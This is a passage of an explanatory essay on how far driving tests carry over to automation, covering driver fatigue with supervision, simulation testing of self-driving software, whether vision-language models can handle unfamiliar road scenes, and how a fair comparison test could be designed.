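Experienced drivers also fail in some unfamiliar conditions. They may know that fog can hide a stopped lorry, but pile-ups show that many do not slow down for it. Supervising automation is an even clearer example of a driving record not carrying over, because the road stays the same and only the driver's job changes. Many of the people in the Autopilot crashes had presumably driven for years without hitting a parked fire truck, but once the car was steering, most of those whose response is known braked too late or not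 at all.

Engineers can test driving software more thoroughly than anyone can test a human driver, because they can run the same software through thousands of versions of one scene and look for the ones in which it fails. Scanlon and colleagues describe a Waymo test collection of thousands of situations that call for urgent braking or steering, and billions of miles of simulated driving. Researchers can put people in simulators too, but each person gets tired, learns from earlier trials and knows it is a test. Engineers can also correct a fault in every car that runs the software, which is impossible with human drivers.

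Simulation could make up for much of what is unknown about a machine, provided the simulator includes the conditions that cause the failure. Engineers can search for perception errors by corrupting the sensor data or the labels, but they have to think of the kind of error first. A driving examiner doesn't have to think of every strange scene a learner might meet, as long as the learner can make sense of such scenes when they arise.

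### Software that learns from more than driving

Vision-language models might give machines some of that general understanding. Developers train them on huge collections of images and text, mostly unrelated to driving, and can then adapt them to interpret a road scene or plan a path. Such a model might recognise an overturned trailer or an officer's hand signal that was missing from its driving data. It could also represent the fact that a person who has disappeared behind a car is probably still there.

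If this works, it weakens the claim that a machine succeeds only by relying on patterns in the places where it was tested. But it does not give the examiner the kind of knowledge about the machine that she has about people. A model may correctly explain why a hidden pedestrian matters and still fail to slow down for one. It may also describe a scene well from a photograph but take too long to do so in traffic. Cruise's car hit the woman 0.78 seconds after she landed in its lane.

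A high score on ordinary driving scenes would not show whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones, because a model with narrow ability could earn the same score. A more useful test would compare a vision-language system with a conventional one in situations that neither developer had seen, with live sensor data and a time limit, and count correct manoeuvres instead of correct descriptions. It should also count how often each system brakes unnecessarily, since a car that treats every strange shape as a person would pass the first part of the test and still be unsafe in traffic.
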